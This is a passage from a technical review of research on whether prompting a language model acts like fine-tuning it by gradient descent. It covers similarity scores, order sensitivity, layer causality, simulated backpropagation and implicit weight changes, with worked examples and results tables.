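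Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 1.3B model with three random seeds. With the scaling, the average similarity of attention outputs was 0.187, almost exactly the original figure. Without it, the average fell to 0.102, and the similarity on the Subj dataset fell from 0.18 to 0.06. Nearly half of the reported similarity therefore came from the scaling.

The attention-weight score has the opposite fault because it never subtracts the zero-shot weights. Suppose the zero-shot weights on two tokens are (10, 0), prompting changes them to (10, 1) and fine-tuning changes them to (10, −1). The cosine between the two results is 0.98, although the changes are exactly opposite. The score can also be low for a model that fine-tuning has moved far in the right direction. Deutch and colleagues replaced this score with the cosine between the changes, which averages 0.267 across the six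 datasets.

### Models that have learned nothing

After these corrections, the similarities are still above zero. To find out whether they come from something the model learned, Deutch and colleagues measured them in models that cannot learn from a prompt. One had entirely random weights. Another kept the trained normalization layers and the trained embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and back, but had random weights everywhere else. The table gives averages over the five datasets for which they report this comparison. AGNews is not included.

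| Model | Cosine of attention-output updates | Cosine of attention-weight changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| All weights random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

On the similarity of attention outputs, a model with random weights scores as well as the pretrained one, and a random model with trained embeddings scores slightly better. Models acquire in-context learning in pretraining, so no learning algorithm can explain the similarity in the random models. One likely source is that both methods feed the same tokens through the same matrices. Prompting adds values computed from the demonstration tokens, and fine-tuning changes $W_V$ by outer products of error signals with the vectors of those tokens.

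The score is the same in a model that might run gradient descent and in models that certainly do not, so it is not evidence for the strong claim. Deutch and colleagues call this match strong evidence against the claim. They seem to be relying on the wrong result, because a pretrained model could in principle reach the same score by a different mechanism. The pretrained model's low score is a better argument against the claim, because its average cosine is 0.1 and equivalence would require a value close to 1.

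The results for attention weights are less clear. The pretrained model scores higher on average than both random models, mainly because of SST5, where it reaches 0.31 and they reach 0.05 and 0.03. On MR both random models score slightly higher than the pretrained one, and on CB the fully random model roughly ties with it. Pretraining therefore seems to make the prompted and fine-tuned models somewhat more alike in how the query attends to its own tokens. This is not surprising, since prompting and fine-tuning both teach the model what to look for in a review, and it does not require the prompted model to perform gradient descent.

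A defender of the strong claim can reply that the experiment used the wrong kind of fine-tuning, or that only some layers perform gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues acknowledge that their scores assume a correspondence in every layer. They got somewhat higher scores with layer-causal gradient descent (LCGD), a form of fine-tuning that passes no errors down through the layers. They also tested only one model, mostly on sentiment datasets. Their results remove most of the original evidence but do not rule out every version of the claim.

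### Changing the order of the demonstrations

Another test compares the models' outputs, so it does not depend on how one compares vectors inside the model. Shen and colleagues point out that if prompting and some training method are equivalent, reordering the demonstrations must change the output of both in the same way. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all demonstrations before each step, so their order has no effect, whereas the attention mask makes a prompted model's output depend on the order.

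One experiment compared how sensitive prompting and fine-tuning are to the order of the examples, using LLaMA-7B and eight AGNews demonstrations in 10 random orders. Sensitivity was the standard deviation of each vocabulary token's probability across the orders, combined into one number for the whole vocabulary. The fine-tuning used full-batch gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a few examples, or Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight. Prompting was much more sensitive to order than any of the three. The pattern also held for Qwen-7B and GPT-J, for other batch sizes, and when only part of the model was trained.

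Deutch and colleagues answer that gradient descent also becomes sensitive to order if it takes the demonstrations one at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment. For example, suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and is trained with a learning rate of 0.5 on two demonstrations. Both have the input 1, but their answers are 2 and 4. If the answer 2 comes first, the weight moves to 1 and then to 2.5. If the answer 4 comes first, the weight moves to 2 and stays there. A single full-batch step moves it to 1.5 in either case.

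The reply is correct, and the experiment on LLaMA-7B does not refute it. Shen and colleagues included SGD, but they trained for 200 passes through the eight demonstrations and took their first measurement after 20. By then a large model can fit eight examples almost perfectly in any order, and they found that sensitivity to order declined as training continued. The relevant comparison with a prompt under the strong claim is a single pass, which would probably have been more sensitive to order than anything they measured.

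They also apply the order argument to the small-model claim, where it is even weaker. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues can be run with the mask of a text-generating model and the same two demonstrations and learning rate. For an input of 1, two layers then predict 2.5 if the answer 2 comes first and 2.375 if the answer 4 comes first. Two ordinary full-batch steps would give 2.25. A stack of layers can therefore run a masked form of gradient descent and still depend on the order of its demonstrations.

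Sensitivity to order thus rules out plain full-batch gradient descent as an exact description, whichever model it is supposed to train, but descent one example at a time remains possible. Order sensitivity doesn't support the strong claim, though, because almost any process that reads a prompt from left to right depends on order. To support the claim, researchers would have to show that the same reorderings have the same effects in prompting and training. For example, an order that makes a prompted model favour "Sports" should also make a model favour "Sports" after a single pass of training in that order.

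### The answers of LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues also compared the prompted and fine-tuned models' answers on AGNews, SST-2, CB and RTE, a dataset about whether one text follows from another. They used one, two, four or eight demonstrations and fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer, chosen at random from the middle of the model or from its last four layers. They tried four learning rates and computed the loss only on the answers, not on the whole text of each demonstration. This procedure differs from that of Dai and colleagues in almost every respect, so it tests a broader claim.

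Two models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions, so the comparison also uses two finer measures. Token overlap is the share of the ten most probable next tokens that two models have in common. The other measure also takes into account how similar the probabilities of those shared tokens are. Comparing each prompted model with itself after reordering the demonstrations shows what a high score looks like.

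Prompted models given the same demonstrations in different orders resembled each other more than they resembled any fine-tuned model. This gap appeared on every dataset and for every choice of weights to train, and it was similar in GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA-7B. With one demonstration, one of the fine-tuned models usually matched the prompted model's accuracy, but the settings that achieved this varied by dataset, and the probabilities still differed. Adding a second demonstration typically helped prompting much more than fine-tuning.

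This is better evidence than the order experiment because the comparison covers a range of training lengths and learning rates. It includes weak fine-tuning, since the weights had barely moved after 20 passes at the lowest learning rate. However, Shen and colleagues also report that most pairs of fine-tuned models had little overlap with each other, for instance one after 20 passes at a high learning rate and one after 200 passes at a low one. By this standard, two runs of gradient descent with different settings are often not equivalent either. Low overlap between the prompted model and some fine-tuned models is therefore unsurprising. The more important result is that none of the fine-tuned models they tried came close to the prompted model.

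The fine-tuned models were also poor at the tasks. With eight demonstrations, their accuracy was 42% on AGNews, 49% on SST-2, 39% on CB and 36% on RTE, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Shen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so a model could do badly by giving a higher probability to a word that wasn't a possible answer. Dai and colleagues chose the best of the permitted answers. With 512 demonstrations, the accuracies rose to between 65% and 75%, roughly what prompting achieved with a few demonstrations. Prompting uses a handful of examples far more efficiently than this kind of training, probably because the examples mostly help the model select which of its existing abilities to use.

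### Comparisons on newer models

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion on the same demonstrations they used in prompts. They trained small additions to the attention weights, a method called LoRA, until the loss stopped falling. The attention outputs of the prompted and fine-tuned models were not well aligned, and the alignment was weakest in the middle layers.

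The two methods also differed in how confident they made the model. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability that a model gives its answers and the share of them that are right. With four demonstrations from a dataset of financial news, Qwen3-4B was right 63.6% of the time when prompted, with a calibration error of 0.12, and 67.4% of the time after fine-tuning, with a calibration error of 0.31. Training to convergence on four examples pushes the probability of each answer towards 1, so the fine-tuned model's overconfidence was predictable. The result shows that prompting does not act like fine-tuning to convergence, but it does not rule out that prompting acts like a few small steps of gradient descent.

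Mishra and colleagues then trained the model directly to reproduce the attention outputs of its prompted version, without demonstrations in the prompt and without using the correct answers. With four SST2 demonstrations, the resulting model reached 82.7% accuracy, against 85.4% for prompting and 65.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. At least on this dataset, a modest change to the weights can give most of the benefit of a prompt, but gradient descent on the correct answers did not produce that change. This is more direct evidence against the strong claim than a difference in accuracy, because if the claim were true, the two weight changes should be much the same.

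They also found that the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning lie in almost entirely different directions from those of the imitation training. This result isn't decisive, because each change spans only eight directions in a space of thousands, so unrelated changes would hardly ever overlap. It would help to know how much the weight changes from two separate runs of ordinary fine-tuning overlap.

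To avoid tasks that may have appeared in the models' pretraining data, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, generated strings from artificial grammars. They tested whether 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, gave a higher probability to correct strings than to strings with one error. With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning worked almost perfectly for every model. With up to 32 examples in a prompt, the models varied widely. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen models.

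Several of their findings fit badly with the idea that prompting is a form of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually needed many passes through the examples, but repeating the examples in a prompt made performance worse. In-context learning also did worst on strings of tokens that are rare in pretraining data, while fine-tuning was hardly affected. The rare-token result is easier to reconcile with the small-model claim, because a regression that runs on a model's existing features will be poor wherever those features are poor.

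Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether prompted and fine-tuned models have high losses on the same strings. The correlation between their losses was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Both versions start from the same pretrained model, which already has higher losses on some strings than on others, and this partly explains the positive correlation when there are few examples. Comparisons of attention weights have the same problem when the weights still include their zero-shot values. The decline is more informative because it suggests that prompting and fine-tuning diverge as the model learns more from the examples.

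Prompted and fine-tuned models also differ in what they can do with new information. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) uses datasets whose facts are separate from anything in pretraining, which allows a clean comparison between putting information in a model's prompt and fine-tuning the model on it. The prompted models generalized better in some cases. Adding a model's in-context inferences to the fine-tuning data reduced the difference. If a prompt already had the effect of fine-tuning on its contents, this extra step should not have been necessary.

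### Controls for a sound comparison

A better test would compare the changes that prompting and fine-tuning each make to the zero-shot model, subtracting the zero-shot values before any scaling. It would report the same scores for untrained models. It would also measure how similar the changes are between two prompts that contain the same demonstrations in a different order, and between two fine-tuned models that differ only in random seed. A cosine of 0.3 between prompting and fine-tuning would suggest a weak match if two fine-tuned models reach 0.9 with each other, but a much stronger one if they reach only 0.35.

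Researchers also need to separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of the task. One way is to fine-tune a model on 32 other reviews from the same dataset. If it resembles the prompted model as closely as the model fine-tuned on the demonstrations does, the resemblance comes from learning to classify reviews, not from the gradient of those particular demonstrations. Wrong labels would provide a sharper test. If some demonstrations are mislabeled, gradient descent on them should produce specific errors, and the prompted model should make the same ones if the strong claim is true. Two methods that both improve the model for different reasons would not be expected to produce the same errors.

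The amount of training matters too. Dai and colleagues stopped after one pass, and Shen and colleagues first looked at the order effect after 20, so the range between is largely unexplored. A sound comparison would follow the fine-tuned model from its first step and compare it with the prompted model when both have the same loss on the queries, using one learning rate for all tasks, chosen on separate data. Ghosh and colleagues add that both methods need the same examples and their own best settings, and that raw loss is not comparable between a model that sees demonstrations and a model with changed weights. They instead measure how well each model separates correct from incorrect strings, which would also work for classification datasets.

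## Checking which layers can inform which

Deutch and colleagues also have an argument against the strong claim that does not depend on any similarity score. In a forward pass, a layer's output depends only on the layers below it, a property they call layer causality. Fine-tuning is not limited in this way, because it changes each layer using information that never reaches that layer in a forward pass.

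### Two routes through a 24-layer model

Suppose the demonstration is the review "A warm and very funny film" with the answer "Positive", and the model has 24 layers. In fine-tuning, the error can be computed only after the review has gone through all 24 layers and the model has given "Positive" some probability. Backpropagation then carries the error down to layer 1, with every gradient computed at the weights used in the forward pass. The optimizer updates all 24 layers together before the model receives the query.

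The model processes the demonstration and the query in a prompt at the same time. The demonstration changes what layer 1 adds to the query's vector, layer 2 works on the changed vector, and so on through the remaining layers. The model's prediction for the first review is complete only after layer 24, the last layer, so no layer can use it.

Adding more demonstrations does not let later layers inform earlier ones. In layer 1, a token in the second demonstration can draw only on the first demonstration's original token vectors, not on the vectors layer 24 computes from them. When Dai and colleagues fine-tune on one example at a time, by contrast, the error on the first demonstration changes the model before the model processes the second. Fine-tuning this way on 32 demonstrations sends errors back through the layers 32 times, while a prompt containing the same demonstrations is processed without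 any backward pass.

Higher layers can inform lower ones through text that the model writes itself, because each new token is output by the top layer and then fed into the bottom layer. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), the model uses this route on regression problems by writing intermediate results before its answer. In the experiments on film reviews and news articles, the model's next word is its answer, so it writes no intermediate text that could carry information back to the lower layers.

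### A model with two weights

A model with one weight per layer shows what the lower layer is missing. Let the prediction be $f=w_2w_1x$, where layer 1 multiplies the input by $w_1$ and layer 2 multiplies the result by $w_2$. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$, the gradient for the lower weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=(w_2w_1x-y)\,w_2x$$

The upper weight appears twice, once in the prediction and once as the factor by which layer 2 scales any change in layer 1. The table gives the numbers for an input of 1, a correct answer of 1 and $w_1=0.5$.

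| | $w_2=1$ | $w_2=-1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output of layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Prediction minus correct answer | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Gradient for $w_1$ | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| $w_1$ after one step at a learning rate of 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Gradient descent raises $w_1$ in one case and lowers it in the other, although layer 1 has the same input and output in both. A rule that uses only what is available at layer 1 during the forward pass must make the same change in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

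Fine-tuning also differs from a prompt in its timing, but this matters much less than the missing information from later layers. With $w_2=1$, fine-tuning computes the gradient for $w_2$ from layer 1's old output of 0.5 and gets −0.25. In a prompt, layer 2 would use the changed output of 0.55, and the gradient would be −0.2475. This difference is 1% and shrinks with the learning rate, whereas the missing information can reverse the direction of even a very small step.

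### What pretraining can make up for

The example overstates the objection because it assumes that layer 1 cannot be fitted to $w_2$ in advance. In a pretrained model, the upper layers have the same weights for every prompt, and pretraining adjusted the lower layers together with them. If $w_2$ is always −1, the correct gradient for $w_1$ is $(w_1x+y)x$, which depends only on layer 1's own output and on the input and answer, both given in the prompt. Pretraining could in principle give layer 1 a mechanism that computes this gradient correctly for every demonstration without any signal from the layers above.

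This works because a single constant describes everything above layer 1. Suppose instead that the second layer multiplies by 1 in film reviews and by −1 in news articles. The correct direction for layer 1's change would then depend on the kind of text, so layer 1 would have to identify that first. Attention weights are also multipliers that depend on the prompt, and the outputs of the feed-forward parts depend on it too. Layer 1 of a 24-layer model would need its own copy of the other 23 layers to compute the exact gradient.

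The objection therefore rules out exact gradient descent on the whole language model for the current prompt, at least in the lower layers. A lower layer could still make the change that would reduce the final error on average over the pretraining prompts. It would then be using an estimate of the gradient, and how accurate that estimate can be is an empirical question. The objection is also weaker near the top of the model, where fewer layers separate a layer from the loss.

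### Why a small linear model escapes

In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the error is that of a linear regression, not of the language model, and every layer can read it from the answer slots of the demonstration tokens. The regression has no upper layers whose weights could reverse the sign of its gradient. Deutch and colleagues acknowledge that work on such problems often satisfies layer causality trivially.

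The difficulty does not return when layers are stacked. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that the output of a linear transformer with $L$ layers equals that of a linear model after $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient differently in different directions. The result holds for any starting weights of the linear model. Each layer can have its own rescaling matrix. Pretraining can fix these matrices in advance because they are part of the algorithm rather than measurements of error on the prompt.

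Transformers can also imitate gradient descent on losses other than squared error. A theorem in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) covers logistic regression, which predicts the probabilities of the possible next symbols and uses the same kind of loss as a language model. If the regression predicts from the last $n$ symbols, a transformer with depth proportional to $\log n$ can imitate a number of full-batch gradient steps also proportional to $\log n$. Like Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues, the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that pretraining finds them.

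*From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that pretrained language models can fit regressions to numerical examples in a prompt, but calls the extent to which they implement gradient descent "a topic of debate". The small-model claim is consistent with layer causality, but a linear model can only learn new weights for features that the lower layers already compute. To learn new features from the demonstrations, the small model would need layers of its own, and its lower layers would need errors from its upper ones.

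### Simulating backpropagation in a forward pass

A transformer can still train a small model with several layers if it uses some of its own layers to run the small model's backward pass. Successive transformer layers carry the error signal from the small model's last layer back to its first, so each transformer layer uses only results from earlier ones. This requires more transformer layers than training a linear regression does.

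*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer with $2L$ layers can approximate $L$ gradient steps on a two-layer network. It also warns that small errors in each step can lead to a very different result, because the loss of such a network is not convex. In *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to an $N$-layer network, using $2N+4$ transformer layers for each step. In their construction, $N$ transformer layers compute the network's outputs, one computes the slopes of its activation functions, one computes the derivative of the loss, and $N$ more carry that derivative back through the network. The last two update the weights and keep them within bounds.

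For a small network with three layers, one step takes ten transformer layers, so a model with 32 layers has room for three steps. If the small network has six layers, the same model has room for two. The construction can never train a network as deep as the transformer, because one step on a network with $N$ layers takes $2N+4$ transformer layers. Wu and colleagues also give a version for softmax attention that needs only four layers per step regardless of $N$. It relies on the fact that transformer layers can approximate almost any function, and it probably needs much wider layers to compensate for using fewer of them.

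They trained transformers on synthetic data generated by networks with three, four and six layers, and the transformers predicted as well as networks trained directly on the examples. But they acknowledge that the trained transformers do not always learn the theoretical construction. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* similarly says that most results on multi-layer transformers show they are expressive enough to implement gradient descent, while few show that training leads them to do so.

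Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, went further by making the small model a language model. Their construction, TINT, fine-tunes OPT-125M, a pretrained transformer with 125 million parameters, inside the forward pass of a larger transformer. The larger transformer runs OPT-125M on the training text, computes gradients, updates OPT-125M's weights, and runs the updated model on the test text. It cannot change its own weights during the forward pass, so it has to hold OPT-125M's weights in its activations. TINT supplies them as extra vectors at the start of the input, where the attention layers can read and rewrite them.

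Earlier constructions would have needed trillions of parameters for a much simpler inner model. TINT needs fewer than two billion, but only because its gradients are approximate. It ignores the part of the gradient that goes through the attention scores, and in the attention layers it updates only the value matrices. Panigrahi and colleagues say an exact version would be orders of magnitude larger. The table gives their parameter counts for inner models of four sizes.

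| Inner model | Parameters of the simulating transformer | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-125M | 1.2 billion | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 3.4 billion | 9.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 10.8 billion | 8.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 21.8 billion | 8.1 |

The simulating transformer also uses vectors four times as wide as the inner model's, and it gets deeper with every gradient step it simulates. Panigrahi and colleagues stopped at three steps because more would have made the experiments infeasible. Even one step requires a forward pass through the inner model, a backward pass, and a second forward pass with the updated weights. The second forward pass must wait for the backward pass to finish, because it starts at the bottom layer, whose weights are updated last. If each of OPT-125M's 12 layers takes at least one layer to simulate in each pass, one step takes at least 36 layers.

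The approximate gradients work well. On seven classification datasets with 32 examples, TINT reached an average accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 74.6% for OPT-125M after ordinary fine-tuning. OPT-1.3B, which is about as large as TINT, reached 75.3% with the examples in its prompt. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that we might therefore understand existing models as simulations of smaller ones. Similar accuracy is weak support for this, and without examples the two models differed widely, with TINT at 72.0% and OPT-1.3B at 57.5%.

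The same experiment also bears on the strong claim, because prompting and fine-tuning moved OPT-125M's accuracy in opposite directions. With the 32 examples in its prompt, the model's average accuracy was 50.5%, well below its zero-shot accuracy of 68.6%, whereas fine-tuning on 32 examples raised it to 74.6%. On the film reviews in MR, the prompted model scored exactly 50.0% for all three random seeds, which suggests that it gave nearly every review the same answer. A defender of the strong claim could say that OPT-125M is too small to learn from prompts, but the fine-tuning result shows that it can still learn by gradient descent.

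Nobody seems to have found a simulated backward pass in a pretrained model. Panigrahi and colleagues concede that their construction, TINT, offers limited insight into existing models. TINT relies on letting training tokens attend to later tokens, because the correct answer for each token is the token after it. A GPT model would have to simulate the backward pass without this kind of attention, and it would have to learn to place the weights of an inner model in its activations.

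Finding such a mechanism in a pretrained model would support a broad version of the small-model claim but not the strong claim, because a simulating transformer is eight to ten times as large as the model it trains and so cannot be training itself. Panigrahi and colleagues point out that such a mechanism would matter for safety, because harmful text in a prompt could train the inner model in ways that its developers could not easily restrict.

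### Fine-tuning without errors from above

Deutch and colleagues also asked whether prompting looks more like a form of fine-tuning that respects layer causality. Their method, layer-causal gradient descent (LCGD), gives each layer its own prediction and loss. It builds on the finding that language models can often predict the next token reasonably well from an intermediate layer, skipping the layers after it, a technique called early exit.

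For each token in the demonstrations, LCGD works as follows:

1. Run the model forward and take the hidden state after each attention layer.
2. Turn each of these into a prediction of the next token, using the normalization and output matrix that the model normally applies only after its last layer. Both stay fixed.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of each prediction, which is the usual next-token loss.
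4. Treat the inputs to each attention layer as constants, so that its loss sends no gradient to the layers below.
5. Add up the losses of all the layers, take a gradient step on the key and value matrices, and go on to the next token.

If $\hat h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at token $i$ after attention layer $\ell$, $U$ is the fixed readout and $t_{i+1}$ is the next token, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\text{CE}\left(U(\hat h_i^{\ell}),\,t_{i+1}\right)$$

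Although the losses are added together, step 4 ensures that each one affects only the weights of its own layer. Layer 10 receives no information from layers 11 to 24, except through the fixed readout.

In the model with two weights, LCGD would treat layer 1's output of 0.5 as a prediction. The correct answer is 1, so the gradient for $w_1$ is −0.5 whatever $w_2$ is. This equals the ordinary gradient when $w_2=1$ but has the wrong sign when $w_2=-1$. With $w_2=-1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one LCGD step on both weights moves the final prediction from −0.5 to about −0.51, while an ordinary step moves it closer to the correct answer, to about −0.32.

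A transformer is less prone to this problem because its residual stream carries layer 1's output to the top alongside layer 2's contribution. Adding a residual stream to the two-weight model gives $f=w_1x+w_2w_1x$, and the ordinary gradient for $w_1$ becomes $(f-y)(1+w_2)x$. With $w_2$ at either 0.5 or −0.5, this is −0.375, which has the same sign as LCGD's −0.5. The signs differ when the upper layer makes the prediction overshoot the target. With $w_2=1.5$, the prediction is 1.25 and the ordinary gradient is +0.625, so ordinary gradient descent would lower $w_1$, while LCGD would still raise it.

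Deutch and colleagues expected LCGD to be a simple approximation of ordinary fine-tuning, but in the real model the cosine similarity between the changes the two methods produced was only about 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets. LCGD is therefore a different learning procedure. If prompting closely resembled LCGD, that would suggest that each layer reduces an error that can be computed at that layer, which is closer to the small-model claim. It would not support the claim that prompting acts like fine-tuning the model on its final loss. Deutch and colleagues see a possible connection with work in which transformers perform gradient descent on a function directly, without passing errors through layers.

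Deutch and colleagues also don't claim that an attention layer could easily compute LCGD. They wanted to change ordinary fine-tuning as little as possible, so LCGD still differentiates through the softmax, which they think a single attention layer could not plausibly do. LCGD satisfies the limit on where information may come from, but how a layer would carry out the update in a forward pass is still an open question.

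### Whether prompting resembles LCGD

The comparison used the same 1.3B model and six datasets as before, with three random seeds. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the prompted model and each fine-tuned model.

| What the cosine compares | Ordinary fine-tuning | LCGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updates to attention outputs, unnormalized | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Changes in attention weights | 0.267 | 0.336 |
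| Attention weights, zero-shot values included | 0.435 | 0.283 |

LCGD did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both corrected scores. The similarity of the output updates rose on five of the six datasets, for instance from 0.06 to 0.18 on Subj and from 0.11 to 0.24 on CB. AGNews was the exception on both scores, falling from 0.18 to 0.13 for outputs and from 0.50 to 0.43 for attention weights. The scores are still low, as Deutch and colleagues emphasize. A cosine of 0.167 means that less than 3% of one update's squared length lies along the other's direction, compared with about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

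Larger updates probably caused the fall in the last row. LCGD's gradients were so much larger than those of ordinary fine-tuning that Deutch and colleagues plotted their size on a logarithmic scale, perhaps because each layer has its own full loss to reduce. Deutch and colleagues used the same learning rates for both methods, so LCGD moved the model further from its zero-shot state, which lowers a score that includes the zero-shot attention weights. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, AGNews had the highest learning rate of the six datasets and SST5 the lowest. The score fell from 0.48 to 0.12 on AGNews but only from 0.40 to 0.39 on SST5, as one would expect if the steps were too large where the learning rate was high. Overly large steps could also explain why AGNews was the only dataset on which LCGD did worse on the other scores.

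Larger updates might also have helped LCGD elsewhere. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but a large change in a low layer alters the input of every layer above it, and the effects can build up across layers and steps. Deutch and colleagues say they could not rule out such side effects and suspect that some occurred. They did not tune the learning rates for LCGD, so it is hard to tell whether it did better because it respects layer causality or just because of the size of its steps.

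The baseline is again a model with random weights. On the five datasets with results for such models, LCGD's output similarity averages about 0.17, against 0.12 for the random model with trained embeddings, though the random model scores higher on MR and Subj. LCGD has a clearer lead on changes in attention weights, at 0.32 against 0.15 for the better of the two random models. However, the random models were given ordinary fine-tuning, not LCGD. LCGD pushes every layer's output directly towards the correct next word, and demonstrations may do something similar by bringing the answer words into the query's attention. An untrained model might therefore also score higher with LCGD, and unless this is tested, the improvement cannot count as evidence of a learned algorithm.

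The results for single layers provide another test of the explanation. If fine-tuning differs from prompting because it uses errors from higher layers, LCGD's advantage should be greatest in the lowest layers, where ordinary gradients depend on the most layers above, and should shrink towards the top. For changes in attention weights, LCGD was ahead in the first half of the model, except in layer 9. In layers 12 to 17, however, ordinary fine-tuning was well ahead, which layer causality does not predict, since these layers still have several layers above them. From layer 18, both scores fell together.

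The pattern fits even less well for output updates. LCGD had a small advantage in almost every layer, but ordinary fine-tuning was ahead in layers 1 and 3, where the objection should apply most strongly, and in the last layer. Deutch and colleagues call the results mixed and do not consider them enough to decide for or against layer-causal gradient descent. Layer causality does limit what a forward pass can compute, but these experiments do not show that it is the main reason prompting and fine-tuning differ.

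The experiment would be easy to repeat on other models, since the whole project took the equivalent of 12 hours on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017. A more informative version would use learning rates that give both methods updates of the same size, apply LCGD to the untrained models as well, and report the accuracy of the models that LCGD produces. Accuracy matters because a step that improves every layer's own prediction can still make the final prediction worse, as in the model with two weights.

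Later work avoids the conflict with layer causality by not assuming that a prompt's effect on the weights must match a fine-tuning gradient. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) calculate what change to a block's feed-forward weights would have the same effect as the context. The calculation uses the output of the block's attention layer with and without the context, so it needs no error signal from later layers. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the calculation to newer designs and tests it on Gemma 3, a pretrained model. Such a change exists whether or not the model learns anything from the prompt, so it is still necessary to find out whether the changes in successive layers reduce a common loss.

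## Writing the prompt's effect as a weight change in each layer

A prompt's implicit weight change in a layer is the change to the layer's weights that would affect the layer's output in the same way as the prompt. A model with $K$ layers has $K$ such changes. They are successive steps of one gradient descent only if they all lower the same loss on the demonstrations and each depends on the error that remains after the changes in earlier layers. Otherwise they are separate changes, even if each is a gradient step on its own loss.

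### The change that reproduces one block

Dherin and colleagues start from the vector that a block's attention part passes to its feed-forward part. Let $a$ be this vector without the demonstrations, $a+\delta$ the vector with them, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feed-forward part. With the demonstrations, the feed-forward part starts by computing $W(a+\delta)$. It gets the same result from $a$ alone if $W$ changes by

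$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^T}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

because $a^Ta=\lVert a\rVert^2$, so $\Delta W\,a=W\delta$. The change has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector, $W\delta$.

Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, $a=(2,0)$ and the demonstrations shift the attention output by $\delta=(0,1)$. Then

$$\Delta W=\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\,a=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

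which is $a+\delta$, as required.

Other matrices would also add (0, 1) to this $a$, such as one with a bottom row of (0.5, 0.5). But for a query with $a=(2,2)$, the first matrix adds (0, 1) and the second adds (0, 2). Dherin and colleagues choose the first because it has the smallest sum of squared entries. This is a reasonable convention, but we cannot tell from the model's behaviour on one query which change the prompt "really" made.

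In a real block, the residual stream also carries $\delta$ past the feed-forward part, so Dherin and colleagues add $\delta$ to the block's final bias as well. They compare this second change to a task vector, an activation vector that researchers extract from a prompted model and insert into an unprompted one to make it perform the same task.

The derivation assumes almost nothing about the two vectors. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) show that a rank-one weight change can account for the difference between any two inputs to the feed-forward part. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model. The formula is exact even when the demonstrations make the prediction worse. Suppose the second coordinate in the example is the model's prediction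 and the correct answer is −1. The demonstrations then move the prediction from 0 to 1, which doubles the error, and the formula still describes the change exactly. An exact match is therefore not evidence that a loss on the demonstrations falls.

### One change for all queries

Fine-tuning produces one set of weights that then serves every query. The implicit weight change depends on the query, because both $a$ and $\delta$ do. Suppose the same prompt shifts a second query, with $a=(0,2)$, by (1, 0). The only matrix that handles both queries is

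$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and it adds (1, 1) to a third query with $a=(2,2)$. If the prompt leaves that third query as it was, no single weight change can reproduce the prompt for all three. Softmax attention makes such conflicts likely, because the shift is not a linear function of $a$.

How close a single change can come is an empirical question. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, took a set of sample inputs and looked for the matrix $M$ that minimizes $\sum_i\lVert Ma_i-W\delta_i\rVert^2$. The solution is

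$$M=\Big(\sum_i W\delta_i\,a_i^T\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i\,a_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

They computed such a fixed weight change for each layer of Google's Gemma 3 1B and compared the changed model without the prompt to the original model with the prompt.

| Task | Accuracy with the prompt (%) | Accuracy with fixed weight changes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding or multiplying a few numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
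| Translating French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Looking up entries in an invented dictionary of 32 | 100 | 91 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |

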